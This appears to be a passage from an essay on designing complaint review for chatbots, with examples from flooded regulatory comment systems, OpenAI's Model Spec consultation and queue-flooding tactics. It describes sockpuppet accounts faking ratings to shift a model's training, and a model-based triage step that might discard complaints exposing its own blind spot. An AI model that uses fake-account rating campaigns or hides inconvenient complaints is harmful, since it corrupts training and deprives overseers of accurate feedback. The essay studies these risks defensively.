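In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles considered charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. The board usually gets only a handful of comments on an item, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

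The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that those three might have forgotten and denied that AI had written the letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) mentions only that "a majority of respondents" denied sending the emails, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

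The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and that many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, board members cited costs and the strain on the power grid when they agreed to consider milder options. Those reasons could be good ones even if every email was fake, but a board member who believes the public is furious may give them too much weight.

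The clearest evidence of AI writing comes from the proposed tax rule on digital assets, where some commenters told the IRS they had used AI. They may well have been sincere people who wanted help with a technical subject.

Sometimes people could raise the comment count without writing more comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the federal comment website, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added this number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. A proposed rule on federal grants had 496,606 comments listed as received but only 164,654 posted. McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter, had described the response as nearly half a million comments. On 4 September, the government removed the question about how many people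 a comment represented, but it didn't correct the old totals.

An agency that must answer arguments can still be swayed by the apparent size of a crowd, so a developer that copies this system should hide the number of complaints from the people who judge whether a complaint is sound. If those people need to know how common the harm is, the developer can estimate that separately from a sample of users.

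### One objection from 30 users

Suppose a chatbot uses an old name for a small community. In one week, 30 users give a thumbs-down to answers containing that name, and 18 of them also write a comment.

Software first groups comments with similar meanings, putting 15 of the 18 together but missing three that describe the problem in unusual words. The other 12 users wrote nothing, so the software also compares the answers that people marked down. If the name appears in 4,000 answers a week and users normally mark down two in a thousand, the developer would expect about eight thumbs-downs. Thirty is far more than chance would normally produce, so the developer opens a question.

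A staff member then reads all 18 comments and writes down their claim that members of the community consider the name an insult. She also records that nine comments share a sentence and that several accounts are new, but she keeps the question open because sincere campaigners also share sentences and open new accounts.

Next, the developer asks 20 members of the community who haven't heard about the complaint, and looks for the other signs of a sound claim. Most of the 20 find the name insulting. Several add that the community's oldest charity still has the name in its title, and that historians need it when they quote old documents. The objectors were right about the name, but banning it completely would be a mistake, and the developer couldn't have learned this from a thumbs-down.

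Staff then try out a change. They decide beforehand what the new version should do:

- use the community's own name by default
- quote documents and titles accurately
- explain the old name to anyone who asks about it

They test the change on a few hundred prompts, then give it to a small share of users for a week. They don't judge the trial's success by thumbs-ups, because most users won't notice the change.

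Finally, the developer publishes a short explanation of the complaint, the change and the exceptions. If it had rejected the complaint, it would have explained why in enough detail for the objectors to reply. Anyone, including users who preferred the old name, can appeal to people who took no part in the decision. An appeal must identify an error or present new evidence, so another thousand signatures wouldn't be enough.

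Now suppose one person runs all 30 accounts and falsely claims that the community's own name is the insult. The developer still investigates the claim, but the members it consults say they use the name proudly. The attacker has wasted a few days of staff time without changing the model.

A system that trains directly on ratings would treat the honest users and the attacker alike:

| Situation | Training directly on ratings | Opening a question first |
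|---|---|---|
| 30 honest objectors, and nobody else rates these answers | The model may change within hours | The model changes after some weeks if the claim holds up |
| 30 honest objectors, and thousands of satisfied users | Probably little or no change | The same result as in the row above |
| 30 fake accounts, and nobody else rates these answers | The model may change within hours | Staff lose time, but the model probably stays the same |

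Direct training is better only in the first situation, where it helps the honest objectors sooner. But someone with 60 accounts could undo the change just as quickly by rating the answers the other way.

### OpenAI's consultation on its rules

OpenAI has tried some of these steps on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and the company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger effort to turn public opinion into changes to the Spec.

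About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

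OpenAI used two methods to look for rule changes that would reduce the disagreement. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and proposed changes. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. This is only one example, but it suggests that people should read at least some complaints.

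Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy and risks that participants hadn't considered, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. So, as in a two-stage system, participants influenced the rules without deciding them.

The consultation is much weaker evidence that a small group can get something changed. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared, and left disagreements between participants for later research. It also chose the prompts, so nobody could raise a problem that the prompts didn't touch on. With only 1,000 participants, the consultation may have included nobody from a very small community. Participants didn't get to check whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

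OpenAI published the responses, so outsiders can search them for objections that only a few people made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way for the public to help shape AI behaviour. To let small groups do so, OpenAI would need to accept problems that people raise themselves and follow up on the rare ones.

### Reviewers with the majority's blind spots

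Reviewers may fail to recognise an unfamiliar wrong for the same reasons as everyone else. The Quaker meetings read the Germantown protest's argument and still declined to act on it. In the formula above, if reviewers recognise only one sound complaint in ten and dismiss the rest, the expected benefit of a review falls from $1,000 to $200, which is less than its $500 cost.

Consulting affected people helps reviewers see problems they might miss on their own. Reviewers still have to believe what they hear, so the developer should include members of the affected group among those who decide. It should also keep a record of rejected claims and reconsider one when a different group makes it. A second hearing can recognize a problem that the first failed to see, as the appeals in the sexual harassment cases did, but this may take years.

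### A flooded queue

Attackers who can't change the model directly may try to overwhelm reviewers with false complaints. In October 2025, New York Attorney General Letitia James's office opened a website for reports about federal immigration officers. Most submissions in one month were irrelevant, including pages of racial slurs sent on a single day, according to Straight Arrow News' *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*. Staff can discard slurs quickly, but checking hundreds of plausible complaints would take much longer.

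IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. The officials cannot identify these comments, and they believe they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. GAO recommended a policy for mass and AI-assisted comments, but the Treasury disagreed, arguing that its flexible guidelines already reflect long experience. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, began studying how they handle comments, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*.

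A developer can group complaints by the claim they make and examine each claim once, so a thousand versions of one complaint take up one place in the review queue. An attacker can then flood the queue only by inventing many different claims. Suppose reviewers can examine 100 claims a week, and an attacker keeps 1,000 claims in the queue. If reviewers choose at random, a real complaint has a 10 per cent chance of being reviewed each week, which gives it about a 50 per cent chance within seven weeks and a 90 per cent chance within 22.

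The flood therefore delays honest complaints but doesn't shut them out. The developer can shorten the delay by reserving some reviews for verified users and community organisations, as long as it keeps some for people who can't verify themselves.

A developer could also let a language model sort the complaints, but the model may have the same blind spot as the chatbot and discard the complaints that would reveal it. Ascher describes a US Department of Transportation plan to have a language model draft regulations while officials monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". A developer that wants to hear about unfamiliar wrongs should have people read a random sample of the complaints the model discards.

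### The cost of waiting

While a developer investigates, the chatbot keeps insulting people. A delay can benefit anyone who likes things as they are, so some campaigners may even prefer delay to a decision. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents said that someone had forged messages in their names opposing clean-air rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a group opposing the rules claimed victory when regulators recommended postponing them. The developer therefore needs a deadline for its decision.

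The developer can also make a temporary change while it investigates. In the example of the 30 users, the chatbot could avoid the old name for 30 days, after which the change would expire unless reviewers renewed it. Attackers could trigger temporary changes too, so these should be easy to reverse and disrupt other users very little. When an answer could get someone killed, such as a wrong dose of medicine, the developer should withdraw it as soon as one report looks credible.

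### The developer's power over what counts

A two-stage system gives the developer's staff a lot of power, because they decide which reasons are good enough. A company may reject a sound complaint because fixing the problem would cost money or annoy most of its customers. Federal agencies have to defend their reasons in court, and Wikipedia's closers have to defend theirs to other editors, but a chatbot company that publishes a bad reason may face only criticism.

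The company already has this power when it trains on ratings, since it chooses how much they count and users can't see the choice. If it publishes its reasons, people can at least dispute them. An outside appeal body could do more if it chose its own cases and could order the company to reconsider, though the company might pay for the body and appoint its members. In its 2025 consultation, OpenAI set aside some of the public's proposals for reasons of "principle or feasibility" and described no way for participants to appeal.
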